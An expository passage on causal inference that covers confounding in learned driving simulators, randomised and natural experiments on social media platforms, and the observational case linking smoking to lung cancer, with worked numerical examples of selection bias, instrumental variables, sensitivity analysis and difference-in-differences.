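Engineers have traditionally built simulators by hand, but many now train them on video. These trained simulators, called world models, take recent camera images and the car's planned movement and generate the images that the cameras would record next. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a loop in which the driving model chooses a movement, the world model generates the resulting images, and the driving model responds to them. The world model can produce four frames a second for seven cameras on two graphics processors.

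Such a simulator could in principle generate the reactions that replayed traffic lacks. But if it learned them from passive recordings, it is open to the same confounding as any other estimate from passive data. Suppose human drivers on a busy road want to change lanes on 1,000 occasions. On 500 of them, the driver behind waves or flashes the headlights to offer room, and the recording misses the signal. The human drivers change lanes only on those 500 occasions, and the driver behind makes room 95 per cent of the time. On the other 500 they wait. If they had pulled out, the driver behind would have made room only 20 per cent of the time.

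A simulator trained on these recordings will learn that other drivers make room for a lane change 95 per cent of the time. This is correct for the recordings, including any held back for testing. For a car that changes lanes whether or not the other driver is willing, the true figure is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 20 = 57.5 per cent. Cameras that recorded the wave would only partly solve the problem. The simulator could then apply the 95 per cent only to willing drivers, but it would have no examples of anyone cutting in front of an unwilling one.

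Realistic images are therefore not enough to justify trust in a simulator's reactions, but several recent checks mainly concern the images. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested a planner inside a world model while the other road users replayed their recorded movements. The human driver's path completed all 90 test events in the simulator. On real frames, the planner made the same decision to go or stop 99.0 per cent of the time whether it saw the original image or the simulator's version. Poor image quality was probably not causing the planner's failures, but these checks do not test other drivers' reactions, because those drivers could not react.

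*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares simulated driving with real driving. Researchers ran one driving system three times each in the real world, in an ordinary CARLA simulation and in a simulation with images reconstructed from the real place. With the reconstructed images, the system steered more steadily and followed paths closer to the real ones. The results are preliminary, but the comparison is useful because the researchers could see how the system behaved when it was in control on the real road.

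*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes how the carmaker Xiaomi tried to improve the data used to train its simulator. Ordinary recordings contain few collisions or emergency manoeuvres, so Xiaomi added videos from hand-built simulators, including CARLA. In some runs it changed the main car's behaviour while keeping the map, the weather and the other vehicles' settings the same, and in others it added a second car that behaved badly. These changes are interventions, so the videos contain information about the effects of actions, but only the effects that the simulators' programmers built in. Xiaomi also used video generators to add a variety of unusual scenes, but a generator trained on passive video provides no independent evidence of how a driver would react.

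Xiaomi's team used the simulator to help train a driving model, then tested the model on 1,000 NAVSIM scenes. The other cars in NAVSIM replay their recorded movements whatever the model does, so a good score there cannot show that the simulator's drivers react as real ones do. A stronger check would be to rank many versions of a driving model in the simulator and then on real roads, where other people could react to them. With only six versions, even a correlation of 0.9 between the simulator and road scores would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.99.

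Even if the simulator's results closely matched road tests, the match might not last once engineers used the simulator for training, as Xiaomi's team does. In the lane-change example, a driving model trained in the faulty simulator would learn to cut in more often, because cutting in nearly always works there. If the versions of the model in the earlier road tests had all waited for a driver willing to let them in, as the human drivers did, those tests would not have revealed this error.

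## What interventions add, and where they fall short

In the lane-change example, if a coin toss had decided whether the test car changed lanes, the measured success rate would have been the true 57.5 per cent instead of the recorded 95, because the car would have pulled out in front of willing and unwilling drivers equally often. This would be too dangerous to try on a public road, but social-media companies routinely run safer experiments of the same kind.

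### Two parts of an observed difference

An analyst can easily compute the difference in average outcome between people who got a treatment and people who did not. In terms of potential outcomes, this is

E[Y(1)|X=1] − E[Y(0)|X=0].

Now subtract and add E[Y(0)|X=1], the average outcome that the treated people would have had without the treatment. The total stays the same, but the terms fall into two groups:

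observed difference = E[Y(1) − Y(0)|X=1] + (E[Y(0)|X=1] − E[Y(0)|X=0]).

The first term is the average effect on the treated. The second, which economists call selection bias, is the difference the groups would have shown if nobody had received the treatment.

In the log of 1,000 users, 80 per cent of those who saw the video came back, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The four models that fit this log divide this gap of 60 percentage points differently.

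| Model | Average effect on viewers | Selection bias | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hidden trait | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Disposition | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Backfire | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0.6 |

Suppose a coin toss decides who sees the video. Users who would return without it are then as likely to see it as users who would not. On average, the same share of viewers and non-viewers would have returned anyway, so the selection bias is zero. The toss is also unrelated to how users would respond to the video, so the average effect on viewers equals the average effect on all users.

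The experimenter does not need to know why some users would return anyway, whether because they like short videos, are halfway through a series or are at home with a cold. *Causal Reasoning Book* points out that random assignment handles even confounders nobody has thought of, whereas adjusting for more than 5,000 recorded features was not enough to handle confounding for the Facebook advertisements.

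Random assignment makes selection bias zero only on average. If 500 of the 1,000 users would return without the video, one group might by luck contain 260 of them and the other 240, creating a false gap of 4 percentage points. Such gaps are typically about 3 points with 1,000 users and 0.1 points with a million.

Randomisation helps less with feedback. Choosing today's video at random prevents yesterday's visit from influencing the choice, but the feedback resumes once the video has played. If a user likes a randomly chosen cooking video, the ranking system will show them more cooking videos, and the measured effect will include the effect of those videos too. Similarly, a randomised test of a heater in a room with a thermostat measures the combined effect of the heater and the thermostat. To learn the effect of a whole sequence of videos, the company would have to randomise at every step.

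Individual counterfactuals stay missing in an experiment, but the average in one group can stand in for the missing average in the other.

### People who decline the treatment

Experimenters can assign a treatment, but people may refuse it. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 randomly chosen users to switch to a feed in date order and leaves 1,000 others alone. In the first group, 800 people switch. The 200 who refuse are enthusiasts who use the app a lot.

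| | Minutes a day if asked | Minutes a day if not asked |
|---|---|---|
| People who would switch if asked (80%) | 40 | 45 |
| People who would refuse (20%) | 70 | 70 |
| Whole group | 46 | 50 |

The new feed reduces use by 5 minutes among those who switch. The analyst cannot measure this effect directly, because nobody knows which members of the second group would have refused. Comparing people who switched with people who refused gives 40 minutes against 70, a difference of 30. Comparing people who switched with the whole second group gives 40 against 50, a difference of 10, which is still twice the true effect. Both comparisons bring back selection bias, because people chose whether to switch.

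The solution is to compare the groups as the coin divided them. The effect of being asked is 46 − 50 = −4 minutes. Refusers contribute nothing to this difference because they behave the same way whether or not anyone asks them, so the whole of it comes from the 80 per cent who switched:

effect on those who switched = −4 / 0.8 = −5.

This calculation requires the exclusion restriction, the assumption that being asked affects use only by getting people to switch. If the request also made refusers think about their habits and cut down by 2 minutes, the formula would give −5.5. When some people in the second group switch without being asked, the analyst divides by the difference between the two groups' switching rates, and must also assume that being asked never stops anyone from switching who otherwise would have. The estimate applies only to people who switch because they were asked.

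### Feeds in date order on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta researchers set up a series of experiments to test whether the company's platforms were polarising Americans. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the ranking algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a summary from the lead author's university. The researchers showed a random sample of them the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual algorithm.

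The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on the platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that, on Facebook, the feed also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. Yet after three months, the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

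Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the control group's feed had changed during the experiment. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking algorithm to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent from 3 November until the following March.

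Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the changes reduced such content in the algorithmic feed by 24 per cent for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and had no effect on the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less than the chronological feed, but only by about 32 per cent. This estimate is rough because the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently, and the dates when most of the 63 changes took effect are not public.

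Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a fair defence of the experiment, because assignment was still random and the comparison correctly estimates the effect of replacing the algorithm Facebook was running that autumn. But the comparison does not justify conclusions about Facebook's algorithm in normal times, which many readers wanted. Bagchi and colleagues add that researchers register their plans in advance while platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company could in principle improve its behaviour while it knew researchers were studying it.

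### Paying people to leave

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a more drastic intervention from the same collaboration. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27 per cent were offered $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the others were offered $25 to stay off for just the first week.

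The researchers paid the control group to leave briefly so that everyone in the study had agreed to deactivate an account and knew the study was about deactivation. This made it less likely that one group would drop out more often or tell the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Because both groups left, the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

People who left Facebook reported being slightly happier, less anxious and less depressed, by 0.060 standard deviations on a combined index. The average psychological intervention in one review improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations. That result was statistically significant on its own, but the researchers were examining 61 main outcomes, and about three of those would appear significant by chance even if leaving had no effect. After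 correction for this, the Instagram result was no longer significant.

In the Facebook sample, the two randomised groups also happened to differ in emotional state before anyone deactivated their account. The researchers, who had measured emotional state beforehand, judged that this difference was unlikely to have affected the results much.

Phone records showed that people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The study therefore mainly compares using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps. Taking away a teenager's phone is a different intervention because it removes those other apps too.

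### Two experiments on X

Researchers have also found ways to intervene without a platform's help. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent had not, so the researchers could study the effects of both switching it on and switching it off.

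| Share of users who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | Assigned the algorithmic feed | Assigned the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Previously on the chronological feed | 25.2% | 19.6% |
| Previously on the algorithmic feed | 23.4% | 22.4% |

Switching on the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the policy and current-events questions. Switching it off made no significant difference. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

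These are the effects of being assigned a feed. About 85 per cent of participants said they mostly or always kept to the one they were assigned. If this share was the same in both groups, 85 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of the other were using the algorithm, a difference of 70 percentage points. Dividing 0.12 by 0.7 gives an effect of about 0.17 for those who complied.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by feedback. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users started following them. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so it then contained more conservative posts too. The share of posts by conservative accounts in chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher among people the experiment had moved onto the algorithm than among those who had stayed off it. Switching the algorithm off does not undo this,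 which might explain why Guess and colleagues, who only switched it off, found no effect on attitudes in 2020. Leaving a platform altogether does cut people off from the accounts they follow, and in a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment only partly supports it. The study assigned each person a feed at random, but people had chosen their previous feed themselves. The comparison within each row of the table is therefore randomised, while the comparison between rows is between two self-selected groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated and used X more for news. Reweighting the data for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, might contribute to it.

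A second experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), changed the mix of posts within the algorithmic feed. *Science* published the study a year later as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The 1,256 participants, recruited during the 2024 presidential campaign, installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it reached the screen. A language model scored each political post on eight factors, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved flagged posts down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others.

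People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate either change with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American partisans. The effects were about the same size even though the first group's exposure fell by 91 per cent and the second group's rose by only 23 per cent. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 2 degrees, so the results are weak evidence of how the effect depends on the number of posts.

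The two studies are compatible, although only one changed people's feelings about the other party. Piccardi and colleagues altered a single kind of post in the feed, while turning on X's algorithm changes many things at once, including how much entertainment and news people see.

### When one user's treatment affects another

On a social network, one person's treatment often affects other people's outcomes, a problem called interference. Suppose a new sharing button adds 2 minutes a day to the use of anyone who has it. It also gives their friends more to read, which adds as much as 4 minutes to a person's daily use, in proportion to the share of that person's friends who have the button. If a randomly chosen half of users get the button, people with it gain 2 + 2 = 4 minutes on average and people without it gain 2. The experiment would measure an effect of 2 minutes, but giving the button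 to everyone would add 6.

In the study by Guess and colleagues, people with chronological feeds still had friends whose feeds were algorithmic. As Iyer explains, the algorithm could still influence the treated group through what those friends saw and passed on.

One solution is to randomise whole clusters of friends. If 80 per cent of each person's friends belong to the same cluster, on average 90 per cent of a treated person's friends have the button, compared with 10 per cent of an untreated person's friends. The estimated effect is then 2 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.2 minutes, which is much closer to 6. But the estimate is less precise, because there are far fewer clusters than users and people in the same cluster tend to be alike.

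Sometimes researchers want to measure the influence of friends itself. Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016), in *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*, asked whether people post more on Facebook when they get more likes and comments. Facebook could not randomly decide who would like a post, but it could make commenting slightly easier, for example by showing an empty comment box under a post so that readers didn't have to click to open one. For three weeks in 2012, it randomly varied this for the posts of 48.9 million people. A reader might see the box under one friend's posts but not another's, depending on the version assigned to each friend.

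The changes raised the number of likes and comments that people received by between 0.2 and 1.3 per cent. The analysis then works like the one for people who decline a treatment, with the comment box in place of the request. If a change raises feedback by 1 per cent and posting by 0.07 per cent, then 10 per cent more feedback leads to about 0.7 per cent more posts, which is what the study found. People who received 10 per cent more feedback also gave others 1.1 per cent more likes. Ordinary regressions on the same data gave estimates four to six times as large.

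The exclusion restriction is more believable here than in most studies, because the box appears on the friends' screens and the person who wrote the post usually never notices it. Interference is still a problem, because the likes one person receives may prompt them to like other people's posts, including posts by members of the comparison groups. Eckles and colleagues expected some interference and checked that their result for posting would remain statistically significant even if the interference were quite large.

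### When the platform picks the audience

Advertisers often test two ads against each other. The platform randomly divides users into two halves and assigns one ad to each half. Its delivery system then chooses which people in each half see the ad, and it may choose different kinds of people for different ads.

Suppose a shoe company runs two ads, one with a picture of a mountain trail and one about a discount. Whichever ad they see, 10 per cent of keen runners and 2 per cent of other people buy a pair. The system predicts that runners will like the trail picture, so they make up 80 per cent of that ad's audience but only 30 per cent of the discount ad's. The trail ad will have a purchase rate of 8.4 per cent and the discount ad 4.4 per cent, although they are equally persuasive. An advertiser who concludes that mountain trails sell more shoes, and puts them on a billboard, will not get the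 extra sales they expect.

The delivery system selected who saw each ad after users had been randomly assigned, so the random assignment could not prevent that selection. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* reports clear differences between audiences in tests of one ad against another, but no meaningful ones in tests of an ad against no ad. Comparing two ads is still useful to an advertiser who will keep using the same delivery system, since it shows how each ad performs with the audience the system finds for it.

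### A few users for a few weeks

Experiments usually change things for a small share of users and for a short time, while policy debates are about permanent changes for everyone. Allcott and colleagues warn that their results might not apply if many people left Facebook at once. Someone who leaves alone may miss invitations that friends send only there, but if the friends all left too, they would send invitations some other way. The people who write posts would also adapt. A politician who gets attention by insulting opponents has no reason to stop when a few thousand readers switch to a chronological feed, but might well stop if the whole platform switched.

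An intervention's effects may fade or persist after the experiment ends. The anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured while people were scrolling was no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment, but the accounts that people followed in the study by Gauthier and colleagues could go on influencing them for years.

### Volunteers and small samples

Random assignment makes the two groups in an experiment alike, but it doesn't make them like people outside it. Another of the Meta studies removed reshared posts from people's feeds. According to Iyer, 14.6 million users saw an invitation to take part and 1.3 per cent of them agreed. The deactivation study admitted only people who would give up their account for $25 a week, so its results left out anyone who valued Facebook more than that.

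Researchers try to correct for this by giving extra weight to the kinds of people who rarely volunteer. But weighting can use only recorded characteristics, such as number of friends or days active. It assumes that volunteers respond to the treatment like other people with the same recorded characteristics, much as adjustment assumes no hidden confounders.

Small samples are another common weakness. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, lists earlier randomised experiments on Facebook, including ones with 63, 84, 86 and 263 participants. Suppose an experiment with 86 people, half in each group, tests a treatment whose true effect is 0.06 standard deviations, the size found for leaving Facebook. By the usual standard, an estimate would have to be at least 0.42 in either direction to count as significant, which is about seven times the size of the true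 effect. About 6 per cent of such experiments would produce a significant result, and roughly a fifth of those results would have the wrong sign. A study needs nearly 9,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.06.

Even large experiments can have few participants in each subgroup. Gauthier and colleagues found that Republicans and independents seemed to account for the change in opinions on X, but said they had too few participants to test such differences reliably.

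### Consent

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment that included 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotionally positive posts, or some of the negative ones, from the feeds of randomly chosen users. Those who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and those who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The differences were at most about one word in a thousand.

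The study outraged many people because Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them. The researchers had relied on the data policy that everyone accepts on joining. The journal later published an expression of concern that this might not have met the usual principles of informed consent, which allow people to refuse to take part. The comment-box experiment from the same year also relied on Facebook's data policy, but experimenting with a comment box is much less troubling than experimenting with someone's mood.

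One defence is that Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, and that an untested algorithm can affect moods just as much as a tested one. This seems right, but a company that suspects a change will make people unhappier has a reason to ask them first, whether or not it plans to publish the results. The drawback is that people who volunteer differ from everyone else in ways that are hard to correct for. Hancock later worked with Piccardi on the X experiment, in which every participant gave informed consent.

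Researchers cannot run experiments on some questions, even with consent. No ethics committee would let them assign children to ten years of heavy social-media use, or have test cars cut in front of unwilling drivers.

### Do experiments just rely on different assumptions?

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) that people expect too much of randomisation. It makes the groups alike on average over many imaginary repetitions, but not in any particular experiment, so an unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. For example, if 1,000 shoppers are split into two equal groups and one shopper spends $50,000, that group's average rises by $100, and the result may depend on which group that shopper was assigned to. Deaton and Cartwright also stress that a trial shows what happened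 to the people in it, and that applying the result anywhere else requires knowing why the treatment worked.

These points are all correct, and the limits described above add to them. But randomisation replaces the assumptions that caused most of the problems with passive data.

| Assumption | Adjusting passive data | Randomised experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounders | The analyst has to argue for it | The coin toss makes it true, apart from chance |
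| Everyone could have received either treatment | The analyst has to check it | The experimenter arranges it |
| One person's treatment does not affect another's outcome | Required | Required |
| People who drop out do not distort the comparison | Required | Required |
| The result applies to other people, times and platforms | Required for wider use | Required for wider use |

Hidden confounding is a more serious problem than chance imbalance. Researchers can calculate how large a chance imbalance is likely to be, include it in the margin of error and reduce it by recruiting more people, but they can't do any of this for a hidden confounder. An experiment also supports the first assumption with a record of how the researchers assigned the treatment, which other people can inspect, whereas a passive study relies on a belief about everything that influences the treatment.

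Dropouts can still bias a randomised experiment, because the people who remain are no longer a random selection. Gauthier and colleagues reported that 22.7 per cent of those who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9 per cent of those who did not. They used best and worst cases for who had left to calculate how far this difference could have distorted the results, and concluded that it did not explain them.

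Deaton and Cartwright's warning matters most when researchers apply a result to a different setting. Facebook's algorithm may also have changed people's opinions when they first encountered it, before Guess and colleagues could observe the change, but the X experiment cannot establish this. X was a more political platform under a different owner, and neither experiment switched on Facebook's algorithm for people who had never used it.

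## What observation can establish when assumptions are added

Scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer mainly from records of what people had chosen to do. No researcher has ever randomly assigned teenagers to take up smoking. This is the most serious objection to the claim that passive data cannot establish causation by itself. To answer it, we need to know what the scientists used besides the records.

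### Smoking and lung cancer

By 1958, nineteen investigations had found more lung cancer among smokers. Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, objected that they all repeated the same kind of evidence. Something else, such as genes, might cause both the desire to smoke and the cancer. Or the disease might come first, if a slight irritation in the lungs made people reach for a cigarette. Fisher, who had pioneered randomised experiments in farming, said that banning a thousand teenagers from smoking and making another thousand smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day would settle the matter, though he accepted that nobody could do this.

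Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, replied that the excess risk among smokers was too large for a hidden factor to explain. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden trait causes the cancer. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the trait and p₀ the share of non-smokers. Let r₁ be the risk of cancer for people with the trait and r₀ the risk for everyone else. The risk for smokers divided by the risk for non-smokers is then

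[p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀] / [p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀].

This ratio is largest when r₀ is zero, so that only people with the trait ever get the disease, and it then equals p₁/p₀. For the trait alone to explain why smokers have nine times the risk, it must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If one non-smoker in ten has it, at least nine smokers in ten must have it. A more ordinary trait, which multiplied the risk by ten and was present in 60 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers, would give smokers only 2.3 times the risk.

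The risk also rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. Burney (1959), then the US Surgeon General, gave annual lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. To explain the rate among heavy smokers, the trait would have to be 24 times as common among them as among non-smokers, and steadily more common from each group to the next.

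This arithmetic leaves open whether such a trait exists. To rule one out, researchers needed to know something about people and lungs. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, quoted in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, argued that anything so closely tied to smoking "should be easily detectable", and nobody had detected it. Lung cancer deaths were also rising sharply, and a population's genes do not change that fast. People who gave up smoking had a lower risk afterwards, especially if they had stopped at least ten years before. To explain the link, Fisher's irritation would have had to begin in adolescence, when many smokers start, decades before the cancer.

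Some of these facts have other explanations. For example, people who find it easy to quit may never have been at much risk. Fisher could also point out that fewer cancer patients than other patients said they inhaled, though the investigators thought that patients had probably misunderstood the question. But a rival theory would have to explain all the evidence at once, including laboratory experiments on animals. Those experiments are interventions, so the case did not rest entirely on passive data.

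Background knowledge also helped the Surgeon General's committee decide which studies to trust. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, seven studies that followed people over time found that smokers died of lung cancer at 4.9 to 20.2 times the rate of non-smokers. Two studies by the American Tobacco Company found no increase among tobacco workers. The committee rejected both because they compared workers, who were healthy enough to hold a job, with the general population, and had no record of which workers smoked.

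Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, wrote that a mathematical proof would never be possible. He thought action against smoking would be justified if the indications against it were strong and any other main cause was highly improbable. By 1964 the evidence met that standard. Researchers had established a cause from passive data and a well-supported assumption about hidden traits.

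### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Cornfield's argument was the beginning of modern sensitivity analysis. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, gives a sharper version that Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele proved in 2016. If a trait is a times as common among the exposed and multiplies the risk of the outcome by b, it can produce a risk ratio of at most

ab / (a + b − 1).

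A trait 12 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers would have to multiply the risk of cancer by 33 to produce a ninefold difference in risk. If the two ratios are equal, both must reach a number called the E-value, which is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) for an observed risk ratio RR.

| Observed risk ratio | Example | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | An advertisement that seems to raise sales by 5 per cent | 1.3 |
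| 2 | A doubled risk | 3.4 |
| 9 | Smokers in Cornfield's argument | 17.5 |
| 24 | Heavy smokers in Burney's figures | 47.5 |

Hidden traits as strong as those in the top row are very common, so the success of observational research on smoking gives little reason to trust observational estimates of the effects of advertisements.

Some analysts use a looser rule. *The impossible confounder* (2025), which applies Cornfield's reasoning to COVID-19 vaccines, requires only that a × b be at least as large as the observed ratio. A trait with a = 3 and b = 3 might then explain a ratio of 9, whereas under Ding and VanderWeele's formula it could explain a ratio of 1.8 at most. The looser rule is valid, but it fails to exclude many confounders that are too weak to explain the observed ratio.

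Leppälä's example shows how much outside knowledge matters in judging whether a confounder can explain an association. The odds of type 2 diabetes are about 1.6 times as high among people who had only formula milk as babies as among those who were breastfed. This may be because mothers with diabetes breastfeed less and also pass on a risk of the disease. On a first calculation, this could explain the whole difference if mothers who never breastfed had at least 1.35 times the risk of diabetes, and a review had found that they had 1.36 times the risk. But that calculation allows for a population in which almost three quarters of mothers have diabetes. If the share is below 30 per cent, the odds ratio between not breastfeeding and the mother's diabetes would have to be about 5.7. The review's figure implies 1.63 at most, so the mother's diabetes would be much too weak an explanation.

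Analysts can also look for signs of hidden confounding with a negative control, which Tjandra and colleagues describe as an analysis of a treatment that experts know has no effect. For the shoe advertisement, they could do a similar check by estimating its effect on purchases in the week before it ran. A nonzero result would reveal a difference between the groups. A result of zero would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a new interest in running might begin just as the advertisement appears.

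### The front-door formula

An analyst can sometimes estimate an effect exactly even though a confounder is hidden, for example with Pearl's front-door formula, which uses a mediator. Suppose the baseline risk of lung cancer is 1 per cent, tar in the lungs adds 5 percentage points and a hidden gene adds 10. Half the population smokes. The gene is present in 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers, while 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. If smoking does harm only through tar, its true effect is 0.6 × 5 = 3 percentage points, and an analyst can use the formula to calculate this from records that contain nothing about the gene.

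| Risk of cancer | With tar | Without tar | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| Non-smokers | 7% | 2% | 3% |

The raw gap is 11 points. But the gene does not influence who has tar, except by influencing who smokes, so the effect of smoking on tar is simply the difference between 80 and 20 per cent. The effect of tar on cancer is confounded, but only through smoking, which the records include. The analyst can therefore adjust for smoking. With M for tar, the two steps combine into

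P(Y=1|do(X=x)) = Σ_m P(M=m|X=x) Σ_x′ P(Y=1|M=m, X=x′) P(X=x′).

Averaged over smokers and non-smokers, the risk is 11 per cent with tar and 6 per cent without. If everyone smoked, the risk would be 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 = 10 per cent, and if nobody did, it would be 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 6 = 7 per cent. The difference is 3 points, which is correct.

The formula typically fails when the cause also affects the outcome by a second route. If smoking added another 4 points through gases that leave no tar, the true effect would be 7 points and the formula would still give 3. It also fails if the gene affects how much tar the lungs retain. Few real mediators are isolated enough to avoid both problems. Marc Bellemare, Jeffrey Bloem and Noah Wexler found a fairly plausible one in ride-hailing, where agreeing to share a ride affects the tip through whether the app finds another passenger. Even there, busy districts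 have more shared rides and people in them may tip differently, so the analyst has to adjust for time and place.

### Instruments that nobody designed

An experimenter can create an instrument by randomly asking people to switch feeds, but passive records sometimes contain natural ones. Lorenzo Coviello, James Fowler and colleagues (2014) used rain to study whether moods spread between friends on Facebook. Rain makes people post gloomier messages. If it rains in one city and their friends in a dry city then become gloomier too, the posts are a likely reason, because rain doesn't depend on the tastes that made these people friends.

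Suppose a rainy day adds 10 gloomy posts per 1,000 people in the wet city and 5 per 1,000 among their friends elsewhere. If the rain affects the distant friends only through the posts, an assumption called the exclusion restriction, each gloomy post leads to 5/10 = 0.5 more among the friends. The assumption would fail if the rain also stopped a football match that the friends had planned to watch on television.

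Even a small violation can cause a large error. Let β be the true effect of a post, π the effect of rain on posts in the wet city, and d the effect of rain on distant friends by any other route. The analyst's estimate is

(βπ + d)/π = β + d/π.

If d is 2 posts per 1,000 people and π is 10, the error is 0.2. If π is only 2, the error is 1, twice the true effect in the example. Rain's actual effect is weak, changing the number of gloomy posts by only about 1 per cent, so the exclusion restriction has to hold very closely. Analysts can measure π but generally not d.

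### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that changes who gets a treatment, in a way that has little to do with the outcome. Facebook's spread through American colleges was one. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges at different times before opening to the general public in September 2006 (Medical Xpress, 2022). In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates Facebook reached different colleges with surveys of students' mental health.

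Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Suppose Facebook reaches College A in the autumn and College B a year later.

| Students reporting depression | Spring before | Spring after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College A (gets Facebook) | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| College B (does not yet) | 22% | 25% | +3 points |

The gap between the two colleges in the second spring is 1 point, but this doesn't account for the better health of College A's students at the start. College A's own change is 6 points, which includes the effect of whatever was making students everywhere more depressed. Subtracting the other college's change from College A's gives 3 points. Any difference between the colleges that stays constant cancels out, even if nobody has recorded it.

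Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations on a combined index. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. Further evidence suggested that the cause was unfavourable comparison with other students. The effect is similar in size to the 0.060 standard deviations that Allcott and colleagues measured when they paid people to leave Facebook, although they studied individuals leaving rather than Facebook arriving in a whole community.

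The main objection is that Facebook did not arrive at colleges in random order, but went to many of the most selective ones early. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at early and late colleges. If pressure on students was growing faster at selective colleges, the estimated effect of Facebook would include the harm from that extra pressure. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that the colleges were diverging before Facebook arrived. This makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it, because how mental health would have changed afterwards without Facebook is a missing counterfactual.

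The staggered rollout can also bias a simple regression. Once College B gets Facebook, the regression may compare it with College A, which already has Facebook. If the harm at College A is still growing, say from 3 points to 5, the regression will subtract those 2 extra points from its estimate of the effect at College B. Newer methods avoid this by using only colleges that do not yet have Facebook for comparison. For most of this period Facebook was a website of student profiles without a news feed, so the result is limited evidence about later versions.

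### Learning the arrows from the data

The formulas above start from a causal graph that somebody has drawn. Causal discovery algorithms try to work out the graph from the data, mainly by checking which variables are independent of each other. The fire alarm that smoke or a power surge can set off illustrates this if we add a fourth variable, whether people leave the building.

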